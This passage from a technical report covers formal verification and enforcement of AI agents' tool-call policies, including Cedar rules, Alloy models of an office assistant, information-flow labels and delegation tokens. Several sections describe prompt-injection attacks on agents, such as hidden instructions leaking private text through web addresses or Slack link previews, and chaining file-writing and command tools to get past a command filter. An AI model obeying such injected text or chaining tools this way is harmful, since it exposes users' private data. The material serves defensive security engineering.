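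In one example, an application puts jobs in one queue and collects the results from another, and the policies for both queues stop allowing access after the same deadline. Alloy found that the application could submit a job exactly at the deadline and then be refused the result. The flaw involves two requests, each of which gets the decision its policy specifies. The search needed only six data values to find it.

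The Oxford group also used Alloy to write a policy. Simply asking Alloy for a policy that meets the requirements doesn't work, because it tends to return one along with a set of requests that doesn't test it. Instead, Alloy first finds a policy that gives the right decision on a list of example requests, then searches for a request that the policy gets wrong. That request is added to the list, and the two steps are repeated. After six rounds, the group had a policy of two rules that passed every check up to a size of 20. They warned that a complicated policy might need an impractical number of examples.

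### Solvers that read the policy itself

Writing a model in Alloy is practical for a research group with one policy. But Amazon's customers write their own policies and change them constantly, so nobody can maintain a separate formal model of each. These policies also contain many text patterns and network address ranges, which Alloy can handle only by limiting the number of possible values.

Amazon's Zelkova tool translates policy text into formulas for SMT solvers, so the search needs no scope. Amazon built it into a service that warns customers when a policy gives outsiders access, and by 2022 Zelkova was running about a billion solver queries a day.

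Outside Amazon, Vatsa and colleagues took 41 AWS policies from user forums, altered them automatically, and compared 546 altered versions with their originals. The altered policy was more permissive in 302 cases, less permissive in 48, equivalent in 126 and incomparable in 44. The solver timed out on the other 26. These results suggest that about 95% of comparisons finish, even though the policy language wasn't designed for analysis. They don't show how often real edits loosen access, because a program made the alterations.

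The same researchers built a tool that describes the whole difference between two policies as a text pattern, whereas a solver would return one example. In a user study, the tool raised people's accuracy on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change from 39% to 93%. Asking a language model to read the policy worked less well. The reasoning models they tested predicted 59% to 68% of decisions correctly, where guessing would score 50%. These models were from the Grok 3 generation and newer ones probably do better, but a solver's answer doesn't depend on which language model is available.

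Amazon restricted the Cedar language so that analysis would be exact. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that Cedar has no loops and no operations that depend on stored state. Rule order makes no difference, a `forbid` rule always overrides a `permit` rule, and any request that no rule matches is denied. Each rule therefore becomes a formula of fixed size over values of known types. The formula has a solution exactly when some request gets the decision in question. This removes both weaknesses that Hughes and Bultan reported, the size limit and the functions that could return anything. The restrictions also keep decisions fast, typically under a millisecond according to AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe*. However, they prevent a rule from counting or storing past requests, so Cedar cannot express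 "at most five emails an hour".

### Cedar rules for tool calls

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service that applies Cedar to AI agents. AgentCore is Amazon's platform for running agents, and its gateway is the enforcement point between an agent and its tools. The service uses the tools' MCP descriptions to generate a schema, which lists the tools and the types of their arguments, so that Cedar rules can refer to a specific tool and its arguments, as the email rule above does. Rules can also use facts the language model can't control, such as a customer's status in a signed login token.

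The checks run when someone adds or changes a rule. A rule that mentions a nonexistent tool fails at once. The analyzer then looks for logical errors, which AWS illustrates with a shop's customer service agent:

- A refund rule requires a customer's tier to be Gold and also Platinum. No request can satisfy it, and the author presumably meant "or".
- A discount rule applies to orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, so it allows every order.
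- One rule permits refunds under $100 for Gold customers, while another forbids refunds under $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. The permission never takes effect.

The analyzer can also compare versions of a policy. In AWS's example, a discount rule has an exception for limited-edition products, and an edit narrows the exception to orders of more than 200. The edit loosens the rule even though it adds a condition, because the condition limits the exception. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount that the old version refused. The analyzer's report lists the discount tool as "more permissive" and the refund tool as "equivalent".

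According to AWS's *Policy create and update*, the analysis covers the new rule and all existing ones. By default, AWS rejects a rule if the analyzer finds any problem, though the developer can choose to ignore the findings. The gateway uses a related calculation to remove a tool from the list the agent receives if the policy would deny every possible call to that tool.

These examples show which mistakes the analyzer can detect, but not how often it detects them in practice. The logical checks are also limited because they don't account for the developer's intent. The edited email rule for `*example.com` would pass them all, because it can match, doesn't match everything, and conflicts with nothing. A comparison would show that the edited rule is more permissive, but the developer expected that. Only the second query in the example, which specifies the intended change, exposes the flaw.

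### Checking records of calls

Some facts that matter about a tool call don't appear in its arguments. For an email, it may matter less what the address is than whether the user supplied it or a stranger's message did. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, therefore replace each call with a record of selected properties, such as whether the tool sends data out, where an argument came from, and whether the agent still needs the user's approval. Each property has a short fixed list of values, so the number of possible records is finite. The SMT solver Z3 searches them for a record r and a decision v that satisfy

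(r is a legal record) and (the policy gives r the decision v) and not (the safety requirement holds for r and v).

A language model drafts the rules from tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and attacks that succeeded against earlier drafts. If Z3 finds a solution, the draft goes back for repair, in a loop much like the Oxford group's. After ten rounds with human review, the researchers froze the rules and tested them with four language models on held-out cases from two prompt-injection benchmarks.

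| | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, no defense | 3.1–6.9% | 3.6–11.1% |
| Successful attacks, ActGov | 0% | 0.4–0.7% |
| Tasks finished without an attack, no defense | 65–88% | 47–77% |
| Tasks finished without an attack, ActGov | 61–76% | 43–67% |

ActGov stopped nearly all the attacks but moderately reduced the number of tasks finished. Its rules did not transfer well between benchmarks. A DeepSeek-v4-pro agent finished only 10% of AgentDyn's tasks under rules developed on AgentDojo, compared with 60% under rules developed for AgentDyn. No attack succeeded under the transferred rules, mostly because they blocked so much.

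The experiments don't show how much Z3 contributed to this, because they compare ActGov with other defenses but not with a version that skips the solver. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how many faulty drafts Z3 caught.

Z3's guarantee covers the decision for each record, but it depends on the record being correct. A language model fills in some of the properties at run time, including where an argument came from. If an attacker's email leads the model to record a stranger's address as the user's own, the call satisfies the verified rules and goes through. ActGov is therefore weaker than a scheme whose safety holds whatever the language model does.

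An earlier system, Progent, compares policies while the agent is working. According to Zhang and colleagues, it uses an SMT solver to determine whether each update to an agent's rules narrows or widens the set of permitted calls. In their tests, Progent did fairly well on AgentDojo, but agents using it finished at most 22% of tasks on AgentDyn, where the tasks are longer and less predictable.

### Harm made of allowed calls

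A solver that searches for a single forbidden request cannot find harm caused by a series of requests that are each allowed. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives the example of an agent that looks up a customer and then transfers money to a different account number that it made up. In another example, an agent makes dozens of trades in a loop, each within its limit, until the total exceeds what the firm can afford to lose. Each call in these examples would pass a Cedar check.

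In 2026, AWS released Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with rules about earlier calls in the same session. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that allows a transfer only to an account that a balance lookup returned within the past hour. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that AWS made Dogwood a separate language because Cedar's analysis tools don't support conditions on earlier calls.

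Rules about history are also easier to get wrong. InfoQ describes a $5,000 cap on transfers that adds up completed transfers. If three transfers of $2,000 arrive together, none has completed when the enforcement point checks the others, so all three go through. TLC found the same fault in the office assistant's email cap, and the fix in both cases is to count requests instead of completions. Counting requests would break a cool-down period, however, because the history includes the request under consideration. A rule that forbids a transfer within a minute of the last request would therefore forbid every transfer. AWS's *Temporal policies* adds that a limit on calls applies to one session, so the caller can reset it by starting another.

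In AWS's worked example for a private bank, the rules fail when combined. The bank wants to limit trades to a total of $60,000 per session, require an adviser's approval for any trade over $25,000, and stop trading after 15 minutes without contact with the adviser. The published example writes each requirement as a separate `permit` rule for the trading tool and has no `forbid` rule. Its walkthrough assumes that every rule must permit a trade, but under the decision procedure in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, one matching `permit` is enough, and Dogwood keeps that convention. The approval rule permits any trade under $25,000, so an agent can make three trades of $24,000 and exceed the session limit.

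The inactivity rule is also backwards. It permits trades *unless* the adviser has been in contact within the past 15 minutes, so it allows the agent to trade exactly when the bank wants to withdraw that permission.

In a TLA+ description of these rules that lets the agent propose any trade, the agent could break the cap in three steps and make an unsupervised trade in one. Writing the cap as a `forbid` rule would fix the first problem, because a `forbid` rule holds whatever the other rules permit. *Authoring temporal policies* writes its example spending limit this way.

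### Policy analysis or a hand-written formal model

Direct analysis of the policy is better for checking edits than a hand-written formal model. It uses the same text that the enforcement point applies, so there is no manual translation that could introduce errors or fall out of date. It also needs no scope, and developers can run it automatically on every change without knowing Alloy.

A hand-written formal model can include things that the policy text leaves out, such as the nested mailing lists from the previous section. In Cedar, the email rule might test a value called `recipient_is_outside`, which the enforcement point computes. The analyzer would take that value as given and approve the rule, since nothing in the text shows that the enforcement point checks only one level of a list. Checking the Alloy description revealed the leak because it included the lists and their members. A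 model can also include what a tool does with its arguments, who can start a new session, and what happens between two calls. A team can also write one before any policy exists, when the design is still easy to change.

The two approaches can be combined. Hughes and Bultan's translator generated the Alloy version of a policy automatically, and a team could do the same for its rules and model only the tools and the sequence of steps by hand. It takes less work to replace each condition about history with a yes-or-no value that the solver may set freely, and then analyze the rules as ordinary Cedar. According to InfoQ, Dogwood evaluates such a condition by turning it into a field that Cedar reads. The analysis would raise some false alarms, because it would consider histories that cannot occur. It would still find the flaw in the bank's cap, by returning a $24,000 trade that the rules allow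 even though the condition for staying under $60,000 is false.

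## Finding data flows between permitted tools

The errors in the bank's rules involved amounts and times, which an enforcement point can read from the calls. Leaks are harder to find, because a call to `fetch_url` contains an address but no record of where the text in that address came from. To search for leaks before deployment, an engineer has to describe how text moves from one tool to the next.

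### Sources, sinks and labels

A source is a tool that returns private or untrusted text. A sink is a tool that can send text to the wrong place or do something hard to undo. In the office assistant, `search_files` is a source of private text, `read_inbox` is a source of untrusted text, and `send_email` is a sink. `fetch_url` is also a sink, because requesting a page sends its address to whoever runs the server, and an address can contain a long string. If the assistant requests `attacker.example/?q=` followed by a line from a salary file, that line ends up in the attacker's server log, even if no page comes back.

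Invariant Labs' *Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* (2024) describes this kind of leak in two widely used agent systems. The agent's task was to read customer feedback in a spreadsheet and send its own user a summary on Slack, a chat service. By default, Slack opens every link in a message to show a preview. An instruction hidden in the spreadsheet could make the agent write a link to the attacker's server with the spreadsheet's contents in the address, and Slack would send those contents to the attacker when it opened the link. Both providers fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

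Labels make these movements checkable. In the scheme that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply to agents, a confidentiality label can be the set of people who may read a piece of data. If Ana, Ben and Cleo may read one file, and Ben, Cleo and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cleo may read text that draws on both:

{Ana, Ben, Cleo} ∩ {Ben, Cleo, Dev} = {Ben, Cleo}

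An integrity label can be the set of people who might have written the data. When data is combined, the label of the result is the union of these sets, since any of the writers could have inserted malicious content. A confidentiality policy allows a message to be sent only if every recipient is in the confidentiality label of its text.

When a tool's result enters the context, the context's label is updated to combine its old label with the label of the result. Every call the language model then proposes gets the label of the whole context, because nobody can reliably tell which passages influenced it. After one read of a private file, all later calls in the session count as private.

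### The office assistant in Alloy

For a first search, each label can simply record whether a place holds private text. The assistant keeps text between calls in two places, the context and the notebook.

```
open util/ordering[Step]

abstract sig Action {}
one sig ReadInbox, SearchFiles, FetchUrl, EmailColleague,
        EmailOutsider, SaveNote, ReadNote, NewSession extends Action {}

abstract sig Place {}
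one sig Context, Notebook extends Place {}

sig Step { does: Action, holds: set Place }
sig Approved in Step {}

fact Labels {
  no first.holds
  all s: Step, t: s.next {
    Context in t.holds iff (
      s.does = SearchFiles
      or (s.does = ReadNote and Notebook in s.holds)
      or (s.does != NewSession and Context in s.holds))
    Notebook in t.holds iff (
      Notebook in s.holds
      or (s.does = SaveNote and Context in s.holds))
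  }
}

pred permitted [s: Step] {
  s.does = EmailOutsider implies s in Approved
}
fact Enforcement { all s: Step | permitted[s] }

assert NoLeak {
  all s: Step |
    (s.does in FetchUrl + EmailOutsider and Context in s.holds)
      implies s in Approved
}
check NoLeak for 4 Step
```

The actions are the six tools, with `send_email` split by recipient as in the policy, plus `NewSession`, in which the employee starts a new conversation. The first line loads a library that puts the steps in order, an older way to handle time in Alloy that makes counting easy because each `Step` is exactly one action. The field `holds` lists the places that contain private text just before the step, and `Approved` is the set of steps a person approved.

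The fact `Labels` contains the propagation rules. Initially, nothing is private. The context becomes private when the assistant searches files or reads a private note, and it stays private until a new session empties it. The notebook becomes private when the assistant saves a note from a private context, and it stays private across sessions. The predicate `permitted` is the policy from the start of the report. `NoLeak` requires that private text leave the company only in a step that a person approved. Nothing restricts which action the language model chooses next.

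The check fails. With the scope cut to two steps, only one counterexample is possible:

1. `SearchFiles`, with no private text in either place beforehand.
2. `FetchUrl`, with private text in the context and no approval.

The policy allows each call. The leak doesn't require an attacker, since an assistant that looks up an unfamiliar project name from a confidential file has disclosed the name to a search engine. An attacker can make the leak much worse by hiding instructions for the assistant in an email or a shared file, specifying which text to put in the address and which server to contact.

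The description contains no addresses and treats any argument as able to carry anything in the context. The counterexample therefore shows that private text can leave this way, but not that every such request contains some. A team could confirm the flaw by putting a made-up phrase in a test file and replaying the two calls against the real enforcement point, with the phrase in the address.

### A repair and the tasks it blocks

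The simplest repair denies `fetch_url` if the assistant has already searched files in the same session. In Alloy, this takes one new predicate and one new line in the policy:

```
pred privateRead [s: Step] {
  some r: s.prevs {
    r.does = SearchFiles
    no n: r.nexts & s.prevs | n.does = NewSession
  }
}

pred permitted [s: Step] {
  s.does = EmailOutsider implies s in Approved
  s.does = FetchUrl implies not privateRead[s]
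}
```

The predicate holds at a step if an earlier step searched files and no new session began in between. A real enforcement point could apply the rule by storing one yes-or-no value per session.

The check now finds no counterexample in traces of up to four steps, although a five-step leak survives the repair, as a later section shows. (The library always builds traces of exactly four steps, but a shorter leak would still appear, followed by harmless actions.) To test whether the repaired policy still allows useful work, the next command asks for a trace in which the assistant fetches a page, searches files and emails a colleague from a private context:

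```
run Useful {
  some f, r, m: Step {
    f.does = FetchUrl and r.does = SearchFiles
    m.does = EmailColleague and Context in m.holds
  }
} for 4 Step
```

Alloy can return a trace that performs those three steps in that order, so the policy still allows useful work. If the engineer asks for a trace with the search before the fetch in the same session, none exists, although real tasks sometimes need that order.

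| Request | Calls | Possible after the repair? |
|---|---|---|
| Open the link in the latest message | `read_inbox`, `fetch_url` | Yes |
| Compare a rival's published prices with ours and tell a colleague | `fetch_url`, `search_files`, `send_email` | Yes, in this order |
| Check our travel policy, then find a train | `search_files`, `fetch_url` | Only if the assistant looks up trains first |
| Find our supplier's website in the contract and check its opening hours | `search_files`, `fetch_url` | No |

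The rule blocks the third request unnecessarily, because the address for the train search would contain nothing from the policy. The assistant can avoid this if it plans ahead and searches for trains before it searches files. Otherwise, the employee has to start a new session, which has an empty context. Reordering doesn't help with the fourth request, because the assistant learns the address from the private file. The first request works only because the description marks the inbox as untrusted but not private. If the company decides that mail is private too, the same rule will block links from messages, which would affect many employees.

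Changing "deny" to "ask" would restore these tasks but add more prompts, and a person who glances at a long address may not notice encoded text in it. A narrower rule can sometimes disrupt less work. Invariant Labs' proposed rule for the Slack leak has the same form as the repair, a source followed by a sink, but it blocks only messages with link previews turned on, so the agent can still send its summary with previews off. `fetch_url` has no such setting, although the company could keep a short list of sites that remain available after a private read.

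### The calendar agent

Doshi and colleagues used Alloy in a similar way on the calendar agent whose email disclosed a medical appointment. The agent has three tools: `list_events`, `update_event` and `send_email`. From a hazard analysis, which a later section covers, the researchers derived two specifications:

- Event details are private to anyone who isn't attending, and information derived from them is at least as private. No email may contain data that is private to its recipient. The user may explicitly confirm privacy labels.
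- Each `update_event` call must be followed directly by one email to every attendee.

The first specification needs labels, but MCP has only optional hints that a client cannot trust. The proposed fix is for MCP to require structured labels covering at least a tool's capabilities, the confidentiality of its data, and whether its output is verified or untrusted. Labels are key-value pairs and can record uncertainty. For example, if a server marks an event title as "unsure" under the key for personal information, the enforcement point can ask the user before sending the title.

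The rules that use these labels fall into four tiers.

| Tier | What the enforcement point does | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Denies the flow | Private data going into `send_email` |
| Mustlist | Requires the flow | One email to each attendee after an update |
| Allowlist | Permits the flow without asking | The first notification to each attendee |
| Confirmation | Asks the user | Private information that an email may need to include |

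Rules in different tiers can conflict. One conservative policy that the researchers mention blocks `send_email` after any call to `list_events`. Under that policy, an agent that listed the day's events, found a clash and moved a meeting could not notify anybody, which would violate the second specification. Using a `run` command to search for a rescheduling that satisfies both specifications would expose the conflict. The mustlist is also harder to enforce than the other tiers. An enforcement point can refuse every other call until the emails have gone out, but it can't make the language model write them.

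The Alloy description gives each message a confidentiality label and an integrity label. It also requires a mitigating step, such as user confirmation or declassification (deliberately relaxing a label), before private data goes to an untrusted sink.

Alloy found no leaks once the policy was in place, but this result is preliminary. The five-page paper doesn't report the scope or running times. The only hazard it names is the privacy leak, so it is unclear whether Alloy also checked the rule about notifying attendees. The enforcement point that would intercept real calls was still only planned, and servers would have to start supplying the labels. The researchers also knew about the leak before they ran the search. The experiment therefore shows that Alloy can describe such an agent and rule out a known leak, but not how many unknown leaks a search would find.

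### A precedent from Android

Better evidence on unknown flaws comes from *COVERT* (Bagheri, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2015), which used Alloy to find problems that arise only when several Android apps are on the same phone. Android at the time granted permissions to each app separately. An app without permission to make calls could send a message to an app that had it, and if the second app didn't check where the message came from, it would dial a premium-rate number on the first app's behalf. The second app is a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler.

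COVERT extracts a small formal model of each app from its installed code, without needing the source. The model covers the app's components, the messages they send and accept, the permissions they use, and any unguarded path from an incoming message to a protected function. COVERT combines these models with a hand-written model of Android, and Alloy searches for a chain of messages that lets an app use a permission it lacks. When the user updates one app, only that app's model has to change.

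Bagheri and colleagues analyzed about 500 apps in ten bundles, each representing one phone. For a bundle of 50 open-source apps, they checked all 30 warnings by hand and found that 18 were real vulnerabilities. In another test, they applied eight published safety rules to a collection of malicious apps. Checking one app at a time found 30 violations, and checking combinations of apps found 52. Building and solving the Alloy formula took three to twelve minutes per bundle.

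These experiments concern misused permissions, and the researchers only sketch an extension to data leaks. In their example, one app copies the phone's identification number to the memory card, and another app uploads whatever is on the card. The two apps never exchange a message, so a search for message chains would miss the leak.

On Android, an app's code determines which other apps it can contact. In an agent, the language model can copy any tool's result into the arguments of any later call, so data can flow from any tool to any other. The engineer therefore doesn't have to extract connections from the code, but also can't use the code to rule out any pair of tools.

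### How often tools combine badly

In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) searched 10,121 public MCP servers, with 90,200 tools in total, for dangerous combinations of tools. Their scanner, SCAN-MCP, uses a language model and an ordinary program instead of Alloy. The model reads each tool's code and proposes its sources and sinks. Then, for every ordered pair of tools on a server, it judges whether the first tool's output or side effects could feed the second. The program keeps only chains that start with untrusted input, end in a dangerous operation and contain at most four tools. The four-tool limit works like a scope in Alloy.

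In one chain, a tool runs commands but refuses dangerous ones such as `rm`, which deletes files. It checks the command but not the contents of a script, so an attacker can use a file-writing tool on the same server to create a script containing `rm`, then run it with the first tool. In another chain, a browser tool opened an attacker's page, clicked its upload button and submitted a file from the user's computer. The vendor at first considered this report out of scope but fixed the file handling about two weeks later.

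SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 (31%) involved chains of tools. To check the reports' accuracy, the researchers took a stratified random sample of 100 servers and tried to reproduce every report for those servers in a sandbox. They confirmed 105 of 130 reports about single tools and 19 of 20 about chains. They then ran only the last tool of each of the 19 confirmed chains, from the same starting state, and could not reproduce the harm in any case. This is direct evidence that reviewing only the final tool would miss these flaws.

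The total of 8,422 is less certain. The sample of 20 reports was small and included no chains from servers with 50 or more tools, which account for 31% of chain reports in the full collection. The scanner also misses flaws. With its filters off, the researchers confirmed 27 chains instead of 19, though it reported far more false alarms. It also doesn't look for chains that span multiple servers, which agents often use together. A more cautious figure is the number of servers with at least one confirmed chain, which was nine of the 100 sampled.

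*Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studies flows inside the code of individual tools. Its analyzer, MCP-BiFlow, traces data from a caller's arguments to sensitive operations and from outside content to the tool's result. It detected 30 of 32 known vulnerabilities, while the best of four other analyzers detected 11. Across 15,452 server repositories, it flagged 549 groups of suspicious flows, and manual review confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers.

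SCAN-MCP made about 2.7 reports per server, and MCP-BiFlow made about one per 28 servers. The counts measure different things, since MCP-BiFlow merges similar flows, discards those with an effective guard and doesn't construct chains of tools. The gap is still a reason not to treat either total as the true number of flaws. MCP-BiFlow's results are useful for writing formal models because they show which tools return outside content and which arguments reach a dangerous operation. In one known vulnerability, text from a log entered the context as a tool's result and influenced a later call.

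### Enforcing flows while the agent runs

Some researchers prefer to stop bad flows as they happen. A system that runs alongside the agent can track the actual data in each call, whereas an Alloy model represents only a few kinds of data and has to rely on worst-case assumptions about them.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) divides the work between two language models. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, the first model receives only the user's request and writes a plan in restricted Python. The second extracts information from untrusted text but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the plan, labels every value and checks a policy before each tool call. An injected instruction can change a value, such as the text of a summary, but it cannot reach the model that writes the plan.

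FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop but hides some results. If a result would raise the label of the context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the language model only the variable's name. Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to email the travel policy to a colleague and then find a train. The language model can pass the hidden document to `send_email` without reading it. The context stays public, so `fetch_url` remains available for the train search. The supplier request still fails because the address comes from the private file. When the language model needs to know something about hidden text, a second language model without tools can answer in a fixed form such as yes or no, which leaves little room for an injected instruction.

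With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark. Under the same enforcement, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. Its guarantee covers data that moves directly from a source to a sink, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. For example, an agent might read a confidential plan and then fetch one fixed page if a merger is going ahead and another if it isn't. Neither address contains private text, but whoever runs the pages learns whether the merger is going ahead. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) acknowledges that CaMeL's interpreter also misses some dependencies of this kind. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee but judged it too restrictive because it would amount to banning public actions after any private read. The office assistant's repair is such a ban, so it prevents this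 leak within a session but also blocks many harmless requests.

A third system, *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), runs an SMT solver at the enforcement point. A language model first converts the task and its rules into structured data. An ordinary program turns this into a graph of data sources, tool calls and destinations, and adds new events as the agent works. Before each consequential action, the solver checks requirements such as "no step both receives secret data and sends to the network". The median check took under a millisecond.

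FAVA made the right decision in 90.5% of 801 test cases, but in most of them the right decision was to block. It blocked 631 of 638 forbidden actions and allowed 94 of 163 harmless ones. In the two benchmarks made of ordinary task descriptions, it allowed three of 72 harmless actions. It allowed all 91 in the test sets with structured cases or evidence already attached. The solver worked correctly in both situations, so the difficulty seems to be extracting accurate labels from ordinary language.

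All three systems also depend on the policy. Costa and colleagues report that practical attacks succeed against every design they tested, including FIDES, when policy checks are off. CaMeL performs no data-flow checks without policies, according to *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026). *APPA* (2026) tested another run-time system, also called APPA, and recorded no successful attacks in 720 attempts under its full policies, but 30.0% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded when APPA and FIDES had permissive policies. FAVA's proof assumes that the translated policy and the rules for removing labels are correct.

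Run-time enforcement doesn't remove the need for a search at design time. Suppose a team deploys FIDES for the office assistant but forgets to treat `fetch_url` as a sink. FIDES will label the salary text correctly and then allow the request that leaks it. An Alloy search can find that omission if the engineer's property covers every way data can leave the company, but neither FIDES nor the search will catch a leak through a tool effect the engineer doesn't know about. The search can also show in advance which tasks a policy makes impossible. With run-time enforcement alone, the team finds out only when a task is blocked partway through.

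An engineer can also search a plan for data flows before it runs. *CaMeLoT* proposes static verification of CaMeL with temporal logic, which Alloy 6 also uses for statements such as "always". But *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that Python's exceptions and flexible types make such plans hard to analyze, and recommends a purpose-built language with labels in its type system.

### Why labels warn too often

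An ordinary program keeps data in separate variables, and its code shows which variables each result depends on. A language model instead generates every word from one context that mixes the user's request, private files and strangers' emails. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how this makes it hard to decide which parts of the context to label separately. Separate labels don't help much unless it is also possible to tell which parts influenced an output. Otherwise, the safe choice is to give every output the combined labels of the whole context, so a search for trains to Leeds gets the same label as a web address containing salary data.

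*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) reports that FIDES raised false alarms in 94 of 140 test scenarios where no data moved from the source to the sink. FIDES also missed 23 of 40 scenarios in which data influenced the agent's choices without appearing in the output. Its designers exclude this kind of flow from their guarantee.

One way to reduce false alarms is to estimate which inputs an output used. *Sightline* (2026) tested this with an agent based on a small language model, Qwen3-8B. The method removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels but missed real flows in 3.9% of episodes. A company might accept that rate for accidental leaks. But a formal model that assumed perfect labels would not cover everything the deployed agent can do, so the proof that its results apply to any language model would fail.

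Another way is to divide the work among several agents, so that private text enters fewer contexts. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of tasks of up to 20 tool calls, without a language model. Each simulated agent kept a sensitive label once it had received one. Sensitive labels affected a smaller share of calls when there were more agents, when agents could communicate directly instead of through intermediaries, and when only a few agents had the sensitive tools. But the number of communication channels to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents, and no arrangement stopped the labels from spreading. The simulation probably overstates the lost work, because it counts every call with a sensitive label, and a policy may still allow many of those calls, such as an email to a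 colleague. For the office assistant, the simplest division would be one agent that searches files and another that browses the web, with the first sending the second only the question it needs answered.

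## Delegation, approval and revocation over time

Splitting the office assistant into a file agent and a web agent keeps private text out of one agent's context, but each agent needs its own permissions. If the file agent starts the web agent, permissions pass from one program to another while the task runs. People also approve calls and withdraw access. Checking only the initial rules misses these changes, so the formal model has to include the steps that change permissions.

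### Can a right reach the wrong holder?

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman posed the safety question in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976): given who holds which rights now and the commands that can change them, can any sequence of commands give a particular right to someone who should not have it?

Their formal model is a table with a row for each subject (a user or program), a column for each object, and a set of rights in each cell. A command tests whether certain rights are present. If they are, it adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, a command might let the owner of a file give any other subject the right to read it.

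Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no program can answer the safety question for every system of this kind. They showed how to write commands that make the table imitate any computer program. Each subject represents one cell of the program's memory, the rights record what the cell contains, and creating a subject adds memory. The right in question leaks exactly when the imitated program stops, so a method that decided safety for every such system could also decide whether any given program ever stops, which is impossible.

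Many individual systems are still easy to analyze. If the commands cannot create anything, the table has a fixed size, and a program can in principle try every arrangement. An agent that starts sub-agents and gives them rights is harder to analyze because it can create subjects without limit. A team can cap the number of sub-agents, which makes the search finite but doesn't show what happens above the cap. The team can also choose rules simple enough that their form determines the answer.

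*A Linear Time Algorithm for Deciding Subject Security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) analyzes the take-grant system. In this system, a subject with a take right over another can copy any right the other holds. A subject with a grant right over another can give it any right of its own. Subjects can also create new subjects and hold full rights over them. A program can decide whether a subject could ever obtain a given right in time proportional to the number of subjects and rights.

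The answer is often less comfortable than the arrangement suggests. Suppose a coordinating agent can grant rights to a worker, and the worker can read a salary folder that the coordinator cannot. The worker has no rights over the coordinator, so the folder looks out of the coordinator's reach. Four permitted steps are enough to reach it:

1. The coordinator creates a new sub-agent, with take and grant rights over it.
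2. The coordinator gives the worker the grant right over the new sub-agent.
3. The worker gives the new sub-agent its right to read the salary folder.
4. The coordinator takes that right from the new sub-agent.

Lipton and Snyder proved that when every subject can act, a right can be passed along any chain of take and grant rights, regardless of the direction of each one. Step 3 needs the worker's cooperation, but an injected instruction could make it cooperate.

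Role administration raises the same question inside companies. People get rights through roles, and an administrator may add someone to a role only if that person holds, or doesn't hold, certain other roles. If contractors may not join the payroll role, for example, removing someone from the contractor role can make them eligible for payroll. With a fixed set of roles, a program can always find the answer, but the worst cases are very slow, and a large company may have thousands of roles.

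Jayaraman, Ganesh and colleagues built Mohawk, a tool for finding such errors, and described it in *Automatic Error Finding in Access-Control Policies* (2011). Mohawk first discards the roles that seem irrelevant to the question and searches the reduced policy for errors. If it finds none, it restores some roles and searches again. Any error in the reduced policy is also an error in the full one, but the full policy may contain errors even when the reduced one has none. The researchers found Mohawk orders of magnitude faster than earlier tools, largely because it looks for errors before it tries to prove there are none.

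### Attenuation

The coordinator in the take-grant example ended up with a right it didn't have at the start. Attenuation is a rule against this, requiring a delegated permission to be no broader than the one it came from. If every delegation follows the rule, the safety question becomes easy to answer, even with unlimited sub-agents, because each credential in a chain allows at most what the one before it allowed. However, an agent can still combine credentials from two separate chains, and a file credential together with a web credential is enough for the leak in the last section.

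*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a credential format for AI agents based on this rule. Niyikiza submitted it as an individual draft to the IETF, which publishes internet standards, so it is not yet a standard. A separate draft from September, *Agent Delegation Chain* (IETF, 2026), takes the same approach and is meant to converge with Niyikiza's.

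Each token lists the tools its holder may call and the limits on their arguments. To delegate, the holder writes a new token, signs it and includes a digital fingerprint of the parent token. Nobody has to contact the original issuer. The enforcement point receives the whole chain and checks that every link satisfies

C(child) ⊆ C(parent)

where C is the set of all calls, including their arguments, that a token permits. The child token also can't expire later than its parent.

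An enforcement point compares the limits by type, because an argument may have infinitely many possible values, which makes it impossible to list these sets. If the parent lists the permitted values, the child's list may contain only those values. If the parent sets a numerical range, the child's range must fit inside it.

Lists of forbidden values work the other way, which makes them easy to get wrong. Suppose a parent token forbids the values a and b, and its child forbids only a. The child's list is shorter, so a program that treats shorter lists as narrower will accept it, but the child can now use b. A few lines of Alloy expose the mistake:

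```
sig Value {}
abstract sig Token { forbids: set Value }
one sig Parent, Child extends Token {}

assert NoGain {
  Child.forbids in Parent.forbids implies
    (Value - Child.forbids) in (Value - Parent.forbids)
}
check NoGain for 3
```

The assertion is that if the child forbids no more than the parent, it also permits no more. Alloy can refute this with a single value that the parent forbids and the child does not. Swapping `Child` and `Parent` in the first line of the assertion makes it true.

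In the March version of the draft, Niyikiza used this example to justify a cautious rule for a general "not" constraint. A child had to copy the parent's constraint exactly, so the enforcement point would refuse even a child that forbade a, b and c. The June version drops the general "not" but keeps a list of excluded values, which the child may only add to.

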